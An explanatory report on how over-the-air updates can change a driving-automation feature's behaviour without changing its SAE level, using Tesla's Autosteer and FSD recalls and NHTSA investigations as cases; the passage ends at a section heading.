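# Over-the-air updates that change what an automation feature does after sale

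## What is fixed when a driving feature is given an automation level?

An over-the-air (OTA) update is new software that a carmaker sends wirelessly to vehicles already in use. Makers use these updates to fix faults, add functions, and change how a car steers, brakes and accelerates while a driving feature is on. The maker assigns each driving feature an automation level from 0 to 5. In Europe and some other places, a public authority must also approve the feature before it goes on sale. The maker can still change the feature's software after the level has been assigned and the approval given.

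An update can change when a car brakes without changing the feature's automation level, because the level does not specify braking timing. For example, the owner of a Tesla Model S might drive to work on the highway using Autosteer, a feature that helps with steering, braking and acceleration. According to Tesla's *Software Updates*, a chapter of the car's manual, if the owner has turned on automatic installation, the car installs new software at 2 a.m. as long as it is parked at the place saved as home and has more than 10% of its energy left. In the morning, the touchscreen shows release notes, and the feature is still called Autosteer. If the new software makes the car brake later when traffic ahead slows down, what the owner has learned over several months about when to expect braking is now wrong.

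### What a level describes

The levels come from J3016, a standard first issued in 2014 by SAE International, an association of engineers in the aerospace and vehicle industries. A standards reseller now lists SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), dated September 2026, as the current edition. Its summary has new wording for Level 5, though the scale still runs from 0 to 5. The definitions below come from the 2021 edition, which was in force when Tesla carried out its two recalls of driving features in 2023.

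Automation levels are based on the "dynamic driving task", which is everything a driver does from moment to moment to operate a car in traffic: steering, controlling speed, watching the road, responding to what happens there, planning maneuvers and signaling. It does not include choosing a destination. A driving automation system performs some or all of this task on a sustained basis. Automatic emergency braking is outside the scale because it acts only for a moment. A feature is a specific function of a driving automation system, at one level and for one set of operating conditions. A single car can have several features at different levels, so "a Level 2 car" is shorthand for a car with a Level 2 feature.

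SAE International separates the levels by asking who does each part of the work:

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Taking over when the feature cannot continue | Operating conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver and system (one each) | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2, partial automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
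| 3, conditional automation | System | System | A user who stays ready to take over | Limited |
| 4, high automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5, full automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

A Level 2 feature steers and controls speed together, while the human supervises constantly and remains the driver. The driver has to notice when the feature does something inappropriate, correct it, and handle whatever the feature leaves undone. SAE International states that a Level 2 feature will fail to recognize or respond to some events, which is why it needs a driver. Tesla places Autosteer at this level in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. In the same report, Tesla describes the driver as the operator of the vehicle, responsible for its movement,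 with hands on the wheel at all times.

The "operating conditions" in the last column are the feature's operational design domain (ODD), meaning the conditions in which the maker designed it to work, such as road type, speed, weather, region or time of day. Tesla intended Autosteer for controlled-access highways, except when it works with a companion feature for city streets. A maker may set these limits for business reasons as well as technical ones. SAE International expects Level 3 and 4 features to prevent their own use outside the ODD, but doesn't expect this of Level 1 and 2 features. A driver may therefore be able to switch on a Level 2 feature on a road the maker didn't intend it for.

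Driver monitoring, meaning the sensors, alerts and lockouts that check whether the human is supervising, does not appear in the table and plays no part in deciding a feature's level. SAE International regards it mainly as a guard against misuse, including over-reliance from complacency, and considers it most useful at Levels 2 and 3. Makers do it in different ways. In Tesla's 2023 account of Autosteer, the driver's hands stay on the wheel throughout. For a later Tesla feature, FSD (Full Self-Driving) Supervised, the Dutch vehicle authority RDW describes sensors that check whether the driver's eyes are on the road and whether the hands are free to take the wheel, though they do not have to be on it. A driver who stays inattentive gets a series of warnings and then temporarily loses the feature. With both features, the driver is responsible for the car.

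### Who sets the level, and what it leaves out

The maker sets a feature's automation level because, according to SAE International, nobody can specify a complete set of tests that would establish the level from the outside. The level expresses a design intention. The maker knows how it designed and tested the feature, decides what the human's role should be, and picks the level that matches. SAE J3016, which defines the levels, is voluntary and imposes no requirements of its own. When the US Department of Transportation adopted the SAE levels in its 2016 policy on automated vehicles, it left the choice with the makers. Mobility Engineering's *U.S. DoT Chooses SAE J3016 for Vehicle-Autonomy Policy Guidance* reported that NHTSA would review the chosen level and advise the maker if it disagreed.

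The level describes intended roles, so it does not easily change when a driver or feature fails to perform as intended. A driver who ignores the road while using a Level 1 feature is still the driver, and someone who falls asleep while using a Level 3 feature is still the person who is supposed to take over. Likewise, a feature that its maker designed for Level 5 does not automatically drop to Level 4 when it meets a road it cannot handle.

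The level therefore does not measure how well a feature drives. If two features both need constant supervision, but one makes a serious mistake every ten miles and the other every ten thousand, both are Level 2. SAE International rules out fractions such as 2.5, so the scale cannot express the difference, and it also rejects the idea that a higher level is better. A prototype that its maker intends for Level 4 counts as Level 4 even while a test driver watches it from behind the wheel, whereas a production car could drive the same roads just as well, with its owner watching in the same way, and be Level 2.

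This is a sensible choice for a vocabulary, because drivers first need to know whether they have to watch the road, and it would be confusing if the answer changed with every small change in performance. The scale is misleading only when someone reads it as a rating of how well a feature performs.

The level isn't tied to a software version either. SAE International says that an accurate description of a feature (other than at Levels 0 and 5) needs both its level and its ODD, which together it calls a "usage specification". Two versions of Autosteer with the same level and ODD therefore satisfy the same usage specification, even if they brake very differently. In its 2023 recall filing, Tesla listed the component as Vehicle Software and specified it as every version of Autosteer before the one with the remedy. Those versions all had the same name and level. The filing covered about two million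 cars, the oldest built in 2012 and the newest in the week before Tesla submitted it.

### How an update reaches a car

An owner receives an update in two steps, a download and an installation. According to the Model 3 version of Tesla's *Software Updates* chapter, the download starts automatically once the software is available and needs a Wi-Fi connection. The owner can drive during the download, but losing the connection may interrupt it. When the software is ready to install, a clock icon appears on the touchscreen. The owner can start the installation from the mobile app or let the car install the software overnight. The app sends a notification when the car has scheduled an overnight installation. If the car is charging, charging stops during the installation and resumes afterwards.

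An update does not reach every car at once. Tesla's support page *Software Updates* describes two settings, "Standard" and "Advanced", and owners who choose "Advanced" receive updates as soon as they are available for their car's configuration and region. Tesla can also stagger a release itself. It planned to send the December 2023 recall software, version 2023.44.30, to certain cars on or shortly after December 12 and to the rest later, while new cars at the factory had been getting a release with the remedy since December 7. Staggering a release means that a fault in the new version can come to light before the whole fleet has it. It also means that two cars of the same model may be running different software on the same day, so "Autosteer" can refer to different versions of the feature.

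After the installation, the owner can read the release notes on the touchscreen. An older Model 3 edition of Tesla's *Software Updates* warns that owners cannot return to a previous version. An owner who dislikes the way the car now brakes can stop using the feature or wait for the next update.

### What an update can leave out of date

Countries differ on whether anyone outside the company examines a feature before drivers get it. Under self-certification in the United States, the maker declares that its vehicles comply with the rules, and the regulator checks them once they are on the road. The European Union uses type approval, in which an authority tests and approves a vehicle or system before sale. RDW, the Dutch authority, examined FSD Supervised for more than a year and a half on its test track and on public roads before approving it, at first for the Netherlands alone. RDW cautions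 that cars in Europe and the United States use different software versions, so FSD Supervised is not comparable between the two. The same name therefore covers different software on the two continents, as it does in one car before and after an update.

An update can make a feature's classification, its approval, and the driver's understanding of it out of date, though not all at the same time.

The classification is the least likely to become wrong after an update, because it depends on so little. It becomes wrong if the update changes who does which part of the driving, for instance if the maker now tells people they may stop supervising a feature it had classed as Level 2. If the update extends a Level 2 highway feature to city streets, the level is still correct but the usage specification is not, because the operational design domain (ODD) has changed. An update that only makes the car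 brake later affects neither the level nor the usage specification.

An update can more easily put an approval out of date, because the approval rests on what the authority examined, including how the system behaves. RDW's caution about American and European versions also applies to two European versions a year apart, because evidence about one is not automatically evidence about the other. Type-approval systems have rules for this, chiefly UN Regulation 156 on software updates. The United States has no prior approval, but an update can put the basis on which the maker certified the car out of date, and NHTSA might not look into the change until the new software is already in use.

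The driver's understanding is the easiest of the three to disrupt, and it matters a good deal at Level 2, where a supervising driver has to cover the events that the feature misses and so needs a fair idea of which events those are. Drivers learn this partly from documents. Tesla's *About this Owner Information* says that where the manual and the release notes conflict, the release notes take precedence. An owner who read the manual carefully on buying the car but has skipped the notes since may be following instructions that Tesla has replaced. Drivers learn the rest from experience, and release notes are a poor substitute for that. The Model S owner learned how late Autosteer brakes through months of driving behind other cars. On the first morning after the update, the owner may wait for the car to slow down at the usual point and lose a second or two before realizing that it won't.

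## What can an update change without changing the level?

An update can change how a feature performs a maneuver, as with the later braking in the Model S. It can also change where and when the feature works, how strictly it monitors the driver, its name, or who is responsible for the driving. One release may make several of these changes. A Level 2 feature that still handles both steering and speed stays at Level 2 unless responsibility for the driving passes from the human to the system.

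### Why the level rarely moves

SAE International bases the level on who does each part of the driving and whether the operating conditions are limited, so an update changes the level only if it changes one of those things.

Most updates don't change a feature's level of automation. An update can let a feature work on city streets without changing its level, because the places where it works are still limited. Changes to driver monitoring or the feature's name don't affect the level either. But if an update makes the system responsible for watching the road, the feature becomes at least Level 3, and if the system also no longer needs a human to take over, it becomes Level 4.

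SAE International's definitions state the minimum a feature must do at its level and set no upper limit. A maker can therefore add recognition of traffic lights, pedestrians and stop signs to a Level 2 feature without changing its level, as long as the maker still expects the driver to catch whatever the feature misses.

Here, "responsible for the driving" means having the job of driving, because SAE International describes the roles as technical rather than legal. A court may use other criteria to decide who pays for a crash.

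The level can also change while the human remains the driver. If an update removed a Level 2 feature's steering and left only the speed control, the feature would drop to Level 1, but the driver would be as responsible as before. Tesla's best-known update made the opposite change, from Level 1 to Level 2.

### Autosteer arrives in cars already sold

In October 2015 Tesla began sending version 7.0 of its software to Model S cars. It had been fitting the car with a forward camera, a radar and ultrasonic sensors since the autumn of 2014, and many owners had been driving for months with hardware that did much less than it could. The update added Autosteer, which Tesla told drivers to use with their hands on the wheel.

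Those cars already had Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, a form of adaptive cruise control that holds a set speed and slows down for the vehicle ahead. SAE International gives adaptive cruise control as an example of a Level 1 feature. With Autosteer also on, the car controlled its steering and speed at the same time, which is Level 2. The update raised the highest level available in the car without a workshop visit.

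Even so, responsibility stayed with the driver, who still had to supervise the cruise control and now had to supervise the steering too. Strictly speaking, Tesla had added a new feature rather than raised the level of the existing one, so an owner who used only the cruise control was still using a Level 1 feature.

### Driving, roads and monitoring

A maker can change a Level 2 feature a lot without changing its level. In February 2023 Tesla recalled FSD Beta, its feature for driving on city streets, because of how it drove. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023), Tesla said it would update how the feature handles four kinds of maneuver, including how long the car stands still at certain stop signs. Tesla classes the feature as Level 2 in the same report, and the driver had to supervise constantly both before and after the update.

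FSD Beta is also the clearest case of an update that widens the range of roads where a feature can be used. Tesla first sent it to a small group of owners in October 2020 and opened it to all North American buyers of the package in November 2022. Tesla never installed the software at the factory, so all 362,758 cars in the recall had received it as an update or were waiting to install it. The oldest dated from September 2016. The update let owners use automated steering around traffic lights, crossing cars and pedestrians, which are rare or absent on controlled-access highways.

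Tesla's "Autosteer on City Streets" could be considered a new feature rather than a change to an old one, since SAE International ties each feature to one set of operating conditions and Tesla lists this one under a separate name. The distinction makes little difference to the driver, because the feature is Level 2 either way and the driver has to deal with every event it fails to recognize. There are many more such events in town, so the driver's job is harder even though the role is the same.

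Tesla changed Autosteer's driver monitoring in a December 2023 recall. It told NHTSA that the new software would make the visual alerts more prominent and eventually suspend drivers from using Autosteer if they repeatedly failed to pay attention. The update strengthened the controls, but Autosteer remained Level 2. An update can also loosen monitoring without changing the level.

### Two versions of one Level 2 feature

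These changes matter more in combination. The feature and numbers in this table are invented, but a maker could send each kind of change over the air.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Roads covered | Highways and main roads outside towns | The same, plus city streets |
| Behavior at a stop sign | Stops and waits for the driver to press the accelerator | Stops for one second, then moves off by itself if it detects no traffic |
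| First alert to an inattentive driver | After 10 seconds | After 30 seconds |
| Steering and speed | System | System |
| Watching the road and responding | Driver | Driver |
| Taking over when the feature cannot continue | Driver | Driver |
| **SAE level** | **2** | **2** |

If the driver is looking at a phone when the car reaches a stop sign, Version 1 waits at the line until they look up, while Version 2 enters the intersection whether or not they have looked. The later alert in Version 2 makes this worse, because a car traveling at 30 miles per hour covers about 130 meters in 10 seconds and about 400 meters in 30. On a city street, Version 2 could take an inattentive driver through a stop sign or two before the first warning.

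A reviewer who looked at each change separately might accept all of them. Thirty seconds may be tolerable on an empty highway, and moving off unprompted may be tolerable if the driver is definitely watching. The two together are a problem in town, and the automation level doesn't reflect that.

Version 2 isn't necessarily more dangerous overall, because it might also be far better at detecting crossing traffic. Someone who knows only that both versions are Level 2 can't tell which is safer.

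### A new name for the same job

A maker can rename a feature without changing its software. In spring 2024 Tesla renamed "FSD Beta" to "FSD (Supervised)". The new name described the driver's job better but didn't change it. Tesla had stated in its recall filing a year earlier that drivers must supervise the feature constantly.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles objected that "Autopilot", the name of the package that contains Autosteer, misled buyers. In February 2026 the department announced that Tesla had stopped using the name to market cars in the state. A change in advertising does not alter the software in cars already on the road.

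Europe followed in October, when Tesla replaced the name "Full Self-Driving" with "Tesla Assisted Driving". *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the German transport ministry had called the old name misleading because the system does not take over the whole driving task and the driver remains fully responsible. On its German page, Tesla still tells buyers that the car will drive them almost anywhere under their supervision, and Lambert found that little besides the name had changed. In the United States, Tesla still sells the product as "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" for $99 a month.

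The talks with Germany also covered speed, which got less attention but probably matters more. Germany wants the system to exceed the speed limit by no more than 10%, and Lambert notes that Tesla will have to change the software to comply. The version approved in the Netherlands reportedly allows up to 50%. Where the limit is 50 kilometers per hour, the German rule would allow 55 and the Dutch version 75. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car doing 75 needs almost 1.9 times the distance to brake that it would at 55. Owners will notice the new name first, though it doesn't affect how the car drives. Lowering the maximum speed affects that considerably, but the feature remains Level 2.

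### From supervised to unsupervised driving

By early December 2026 Tesla had not used an update to move any customer's car from supervised to unsupervised driving. Shareholders had asked when it would, and on an October 21 earnings call Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, gave the second quarter of 2027 as the date, according to *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* (Lambert, 2026). The first cars will be Model Ys with version 15 of FSD, according to *Tesla will let you add your Model Y to its Robotaxi fleet* (Mehrotra, 2026). Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, compared the idea to Uber and Airbnb at the December 3 shareholder meeting but gave no start date, according to *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (Modern Robotics & A.I., 2026).

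For now, an owner using FSD (Supervised) is still the driver. TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips*, from August 2026, describes it as a Level 2 system and the person behind the wheel as responsible at all times. That includes the owners who use it for 95% of their trips.

Tesla's plan for 2027 is narrower than what many buyers have been waiting for. Owners would add their cars to the Robotaxi fleet, which Tesla manages, and the cars would drive unsupervised only where that service already runs. According to Lambert, it runs in six US metropolitan areas, mostly in small parts of each city, on low-speed routes that largely avoid highways.

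In SAE International's terms this would be Level 4. The system would do all the driving and handle its own failures within a small operational design domain, and anyone in the car would be a passenger. The same Model Y could use a Level 2 feature in the morning, when its owner takes it to work on FSD (Supervised), and a Level 4 feature in the afternoon, when it carries strangers around Miami. As with Autosteer in 2015, the update would add a feature alongside the old one, but this one would not need a human driver.

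In Elluswamy's account, Tesla runs the operation, which implies that the owner would have no duty to supervise. This does not establish who would pay after a crash, and Mehrotra reports that the insurance details are still missing.

An update cannot relieve a supervising driver in the Cybercab, Tesla's two-seat robotaxi, because the car leaves the factory driverless, with no steering wheel or pedals. This also applies to any Cybercabs sold to private buyers, who may own some before the end of the year. Potter, in *Tesla Will Sell Cybercabs By The End Of 2026*, reported in October that every Cybercab was still going into the company's own fleet, and Musk said at the December meeting that Tesla would sell a few that month.

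An update that relieves the driver of supervising might barely change how the car moves. SAE International bases the roles of the driver and the system on the feature's design and the maker's instructions to the user. If the supervised software could already bring the car to a safe stop after any failure, the maker could raise the level largely by redesigning the human's role and telling people they no longer need to watch. An owner therefore can't tell whether the level has changed from how much the driving has changed.

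### Is this a flaw in the levels?

A defender of the levels can answer that they were never meant to rate performance, and SAE International's September 2026 edition explicitly states that the document is not a safety standard. On this view, it is not a flaw in the levels that two very different versions of a feature are both Level 2.

That is a fair defense of the standard, but other people use the levels for their own purposes, some of which depend on performance.

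The evidence is best for lawmakers. SAE International lists settling the scope of laws and regulations among the purposes of the levels. Tesla's robotaxis in the Bay Area still carry safety drivers, which Lambert attributes to Tesla not wanting to hand over the data that California requires from makers of systems above Level 2. The boundary above Level 2, which marks who is driving, therefore also determines how much the state learns about how well the car drives. An update could move a whole fleet from Version 1 in the table to Version 2 without crossing that boundary.

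A reasonable argument for drawing the line between Level 2 and higher levels is that at Level 2 a licensed human is watching and can correct the car, whereas above it the public has only the system to rely on. But this argument depends on how well people supervise, which in turn depends on how soon the alerts come, how much is happening on the road and how predictable the car is. An update can change all of these while the feature stays at Level 2.

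It is less clear that insurers make the same mistake. An insurer needs to know who is driving and how often the car crashes, but the level indicates only who is driving. An insurer that set prices by level alone would charge the same for both versions in the table. It should eventually find the error in its claims records, but only if it knows which software each car was running.

Buyers probably learn more from names than from levels. The German ministry objected to the words "Full Self-Driving", and Tesla kept its sales pitch after the name changed. SAE International, however, has made its own labels harder to misread. The 2021 edition labelled Level 2 "partial driving automation". The 2026 edition describes it as support for steering and speed that needs continual supervision, so buyers who read the new label will know to watch the road, though not what to watch for.

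Stating the operational design domain along with the level, as SAE International recommends, would distinguish the two versions in the table by the roads they cover. A buyer or regulator would still need the software version and an account of what changed in it to learn that one of them moves off from a stop sign by itself or waits 20 seconds longer to warn the driver.

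## What did the February 2023 recall of Full Self-Driving Beta change?

In February 2023 Tesla recalled 362,758 cars that had FSD Beta or were about to receive it. It replaced the software with a version that it said would drive better in four situations, and for a few weeks it stopped giving the feature to new users. In its recall filing Tesla gave no figures for how often the old version had gone wrong or how much better the new one was. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation of FSD that covers one of the four situations and a close variant of another, so it is doubtful that the fix lasted.

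### What FSD Beta was doing wrong

According to Tesla, FSD Beta could in rare cases break local traffic laws or customs before some drivers stepped in. The filing lists four situations:

- driving or turning through certain intersections on a "stale" yellow light, meaning one that has been yellow for a while and will soon turn red
- stopping too briefly at certain stop signs, particularly when nobody else is at the intersection
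- adjusting speed in certain zones where the limit varies, based on the signs the car detects and on how far above or below the limit the driver has set it to go
- changing lanes out of certain turn-only lanes to continue straight ahead

NHTSA described the problem more bluntly than Tesla did, writing in its letter acknowledging the recall that FSD Beta may allow a car to "act unsafe around intersections". *Full self-driving software may cause crash*, a page in a recall database, reproduces more of the agency's summary. In its examples, the car goes straight through an intersection while in a turn-only lane, or enters one with a stop sign without coming to a complete stop. In Tesla's wording, the car changes lanes first and stops only briefly. A supervising driver would want to know which account is right, because a brief stop gives the driver a moment to react that they wouldn't otherwise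 have.

Neither description involves a broken part. Tesla left the field for the cause of the defect blank. It also pointed out that supervising drivers might notice from the car's behavior that they needed to step in.

### How NHTSA and Tesla arrived at a recall

On January 25, 2023, during its regular talks with Tesla about Autopilot and FSD Beta, NHTSA raised concerns about the four situations and asked the company to file a recall notice. The two sides met many times over the following days to discuss those concerns and Tesla's proposed software changes. On February 7 Tesla decided on a voluntary recall "while not concurring with the agency's analysis", and it filed the notice on February 15.

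In its letter to owners, *Important Safety Recall*, Tesla instead states that it has decided that a safety defect exists. Federal rules prescribe that sentence, so it doesn't show that Tesla had changed its mind. The letter doesn't mention that Tesla disagreed with the regulator about the defect.

The filing contains little evidence of harm. Tesla had found 18 warranty claims that might be related and knew of no injuries or deaths. The earliest claim came on May 8, 2019, about 17 months before Tesla first sent FSD Beta to customers, so at least that one was probably about something else.

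The low number of warranty claims doesn't show that the behaviors were rare. Owners make claims when they want something repaired, and a driver whose car starts to roll past a stop sign will more likely just brake and drive on. Figures on how often drivers took over in the four situations would have been much more informative, but the filing doesn't include them.

### A defect that did not come from the factory

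Recall filings have a field for when and how the maker corrected the problem in production. Tesla answered that this did not apply, since FSD Beta reaches cars only as an update. Tesla therefore had nothing to change on the assembly line, whereas a maker that finds a weak bolt has to repair the cars on the road and also change how it builds new ones.

The production dates in the filing, from September 2016 to January 2023, do not show when the defect arose. The oldest Model S in the recall had been on the road for about four years before any customer had FSD Beta. It acquired the defect later through a software update, probably while parked at home. Tesla identified the affected cars partly from its software records because build dates alone could not show which cars had the feature.

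Tesla estimated that 100% of the recalled cars had the defect, including those on which installation of the software was still pending. Including these cars makes sense as a precaution, but recalls usually cover cars that already contain the faulty part.

### The remedy and how far it reached

Tesla stopped enrolling new users while it prepared the new version. Gizmodo reported that it had paused the rollout for owners who had opted in but had not yet received the software. According to IoT World Today's *Tesla Halts Full Self-Driving Rollout*, FSD Beta cost $15,000 in the United States at the time, and owners who already had it did not need to do anything until the fix arrived. The pause protected people who had never used the feature, but not those already using it.

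Tesla began sending out the fix, FSD Beta version 11.3.1, on March 6, according to *Update Vehicle Firmware to Improve Certain FSD Beta Driving Operations*. That was 40 days after NHTSA had raised its concerns. Tesla's letter to owners gives the version as 2022.45.10, which is the number for the car's software as a whole, while 11.3.1 is the number for FSD Beta. Tesla planned to mail the letters on April 15, nearly six weeks after the rollout began, and told owners who already had the new software to disregard them.

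The recall database gives a completion rate of 96.5%, or about 350,000 cars, which leaves roughly 12,700 without the remedy. Some of those may have an NVIDIA Tegra processor, for which Tesla did not have the new version ready at first. Such a high rate is one of the best arguments for fixing cars over the air, but it measures only how many cars installed the software, not whether they drove better afterwards.

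Tesla told NHTSA that the new release would improve how FSD Beta handles the maneuvers covered by the recall, whereas a release without the remedy "does not contain the improvements". It did not say how long the car would now wait at a stop sign, or how late in a yellow light it would still enter an intersection. Without such figures, nobody outside the company could check whether a later version still met the standard.

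The recall remedy probably also extended FSD Beta to highways. CBT News described an early 2023 update that let drivers use the feature there for the first time and seemed to address some of NHTSA's concerns. The update's timing and contents suggest that it was the recall version. If so, owners who accepted the safety fix also received a feature with a wider operational design domain. The release could have made them safer in town and less safe on the highway, or the reverse.

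### Two updates that created the problem

Before this recall, Tesla had already recalled FSD Beta cars twice, and each time the filing identifies the update that introduced the problem.

Late on October 23, 2021, Tesla sent version 2021.36.5.2 to its early-access FSD Beta users. By the next morning, some owners had reported false collision warnings or braking for no reason. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), Tesla traced this to a communication fault between two computer chips. If one chip had been asleep while the car was in standby, the neural networks that process video on that chip could run less consistently after the car woke. The car could then misjudge the speed of other vehicles and activate automatic emergency braking.

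Within hours, Tesla canceled the update for cars that had not installed it. On the others, it either switched off collision warnings and emergency braking or restored an earlier version, which owners can't do themselves. By that evening its engineers had reproduced the fault and written a correction. They tested it overnight, and on Monday morning Tesla began sending out version 2021.36.5.3. It decided on Tuesday to issue a recall.

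When Tesla filed its first report on October 29, all but 17 of 11,704 cars had the correction. It later raised the total to 11,728 and reported that all of them had the correction by November 12. Tesla had received 39 customer reports and knew of no crashes. It planned to mail the owner letters on December 28, more than six weeks after it had fixed the last car.

This is about as well as a bad update can go. It also shows that an update can harm features other than the one it is meant to improve. Emergency braking is not part of FSD Beta, but a release for FSD Beta users made it unreliable, and Tesla's stopgap left some cars without emergency braking until the correction arrived.

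The "rolling stop" was a different kind of problem, because the software did what Tesla had designed it to do. An update on October 20, 2020 (version 2020.40.4.10) let cars pass through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 miles per hour without stopping completely. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), the driver had to have turned the function on, and the car had to be moving at less than 5.6 miles per hour already, have a clear enough view, and detect no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists. Every road into the intersection also needed a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less. If any condition was not met, the car would stop.

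NHTSA met Tesla about the function on January 10 and 19, 2022, and on January 20 Tesla decided to disable it in 53,822 cars, starting with software version 2021.44.30.15. The update that removed the function came more than 15 months after the one that added it. Tesla knew of no crashes, injuries or warranty claims connected with it. Elon Musk said that "there were no safety issues" and that the car simply slowed to about 2 miles per hour and continued if the view was clear, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Recalls Nearly 54,000 Vehicles That May Disobey Stop Signs* (2022).

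Many human drivers also roll through stop signs, and Tesla's conditions for doing so were stricter than many people's habits. But most of the safeguards depended on the car detecting whoever was nearby, which it will sometimes fail to do. A full stop gives the driver time to notice a cyclist the cameras have missed.

The rolling-stop remedy was also much easier to check than the 2023 one. Tesla said the function would stay disabled in later releases, and drivers could test this at any quiet intersection. "Improved" behavior at a stop sign has no such clear test. A year after Tesla removed the rolling stop, NHTSA was again describing FSD Beta cars that entered intersections without stopping completely, so removing the function that deliberately skipped the stop had not guaranteed that the car would always stop.

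### Did the 2023 fix last?

On October 7, 2025, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, the first formal stage of a defect investigation, into traffic violations by cars using FSD. It covers an estimated 2.88 million vehicles. In *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), NHTSA counted 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths. Some of the behaviors closely match those in the recall:

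| February 2023 recall | October 2025 investigation | Reports behind the 2025 entry |
|---|---|---|
| Driving through on a stale yellow light | Driving into an intersection on a red light | 18 complaints, 6 crash reports from Tesla, 1 media report |
| Stopping too briefly at a stop sign | Not singled out | |
| Wrong speed in a variable speed zone | Not singled out | |
| Leaving a turn-only lane to go straight | Going straight from a turn-only lane, or turning from a lane for through traffic | 6 complaints, 4 crash reports from Tesla, 1 media report |
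| Not included | Entering lanes meant for oncoming traffic, or trying to turn into a road the wrong way | 18 complaints, 2 crash reports from Tesla, 2 media reports |

Some complaints alleged more than one kind of violation, so the rows overlap.

The turn-only lane behavior is the clearest match. NHTSA asked Tesla to fix it in January 2023, and Tesla sent out a remedy in March. By October 2025, the agency had reports of much the same behavior, some involving crashes. The traffic-light behaviors are less alike. A car that enters late on yellow may still be in the intersection when the light turns red, but in some of the 2025 incidents the car stopped completely at a red light and then drove off, which looks like a different and worse mistake.

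There is some later evidence on the other two behaviors, but it is weak. *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) describes a crash in New Jersey in July 2025 in which a 2019 Model 3 failed to stop and killed the 82-year-old driver of another car. Tesla told NHTSA it had verified that driver assistance was on, but it redacted parts of the report, and Lambert's headline leaves open whether the system was FSD or Autopilot. In September 2026, NHTSA received a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis drive too fast in active school zones, and it opened a review of the petition in October (*Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026). Those cars use an automated driving system rather than the supervised feature, so the petition is not evidence about the 2023 remedy.

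The later reports about turn-only lanes don't show that the recall failed. Tesla had largely rebuilt the software by then. Version 11 still relied on hand-written code for many driving decisions, but version 12, which reached customers widely in early 2024, replaced most of that code with neural networks trained on video of human driving. The remedy may have worked well in version 11 and been lost in the rebuild, or it may never have worked properly. The behavior may also have become much rarer per mile while the number of cars with FSD grew about eightfold, which would produce many reports even if the system had improved.

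The investigation also covers FSD Beta and its successor, FSD (Supervised), and NHTSA's opening document does not give the software version for each incident. Most of the incidents probably involve later versions, since NHTSA opened the investigation 31 months after the remedy came out, but a few could involve older ones.

Tesla states on its support page that version 11.3.1 "or later" includes the remedy. That promise is clear when a remedy disables a function, but when a remedy improves driving, it has to mean that every later version performs at least as well in the same situations. Once Tesla had replaced the code, it could keep that promise only by testing those situations again. The reports about turn-only lanes suggest that the problem is not permanently solved, whatever the remedy achieved in 2023.

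To find out more, one would need the number of violations per mile for each software version. NHTSA requested much of this data from Tesla in *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), sent on December 3, which covers monthly mileage with FSD on and off and the FSD version for every incident. It also asked which version of the map data the car was using. When it opened the investigation, the agency noted several red-light incidents at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla had since taken action. If such a fix can be made through the map data, two cars with the same software version may behave differently at the same traffic light.

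### Where the investigations stand

By the time of the December letter, NHTSA had 62 complaints about traffic violations, up from 44 in October, though publicity about the inquiry may have prompted some of them. The agency is examining both whether FSD breaks the law and whether the car's unexpected moves leave an attentive driver enough time to respond. If they don't, telling drivers to supervise is a weak safeguard. NHTSA also asked Tesla to list every related update and say whether it intends to file a recall for each one and, if not, why.

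Tesla's answers were due on January 19, 2026. In April, Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reported that NHTSA and Tesla had held a series of meetings in recent months. NHTSA does not appear to have closed this inquiry, upgraded it or obtained a recall since then. The probe in that article's title ended without a recall. It concerned a feature that moves a parked car by phone, which had been linked to about 100 low-speed crashes and no injuries, and which Tesla had improved through ordinary updates.

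A separate investigation, into FSD crashes in poor visibility, has gone further. On March 18, 2026, NHTSA upgraded it to an engineering analysis, a stage that typically comes before a recall. It covers about 3.2 million vehicles. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the system may fail to detect when glare, fog or dust is impairing its cameras, or may warn the driver too late. This alleged defect is unrelated to traffic law. The agency had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal.

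Tesla reported the fatal November 2023 crash to NHTSA on June 27, 2024, and the next day began work on an update to the software that detects poor visibility. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had received it. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. Tesla also told the agency that limitations in its data had kept it from identifying crashes consistently, so NHTSA believes the count may be missing some.

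The latest known step is NHTSA's letter to Tesla of July 2, 2026, *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, with answers due by August 12. For each relevant update, NHTSA asks for the reduction in crashes that Tesla expected and the actual reduction, evidence of a kind missing from the 2023 filing. It also asks how Tesla defines "regressions", a term the company uses often in its internal documents. In software, a regression usually means that something that worked in an earlier version now works worse or not at all.

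One of the changes under review made a warning less noticeable. In 2024 Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. The alert warns drivers that the system is not working at full capability. NHTSA has asked Tesla why it made the change and whether it studied the effect on drivers' ability to recognize that they needed to take over.

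## What did the December 2023 recall of Autosteer change, and did it work?

In December 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars because Autosteer might not do enough to keep drivers attentive. The new software changed how the car supervises the driver but not how it steers. By the end of 2025, 98.8% of the cars had it. It is still unclear whether the update made drivers more attentive. NHTSA began investigating that in April 2024 and, as of early December 2026, does not appear to have published an answer.

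### A defect that takes two

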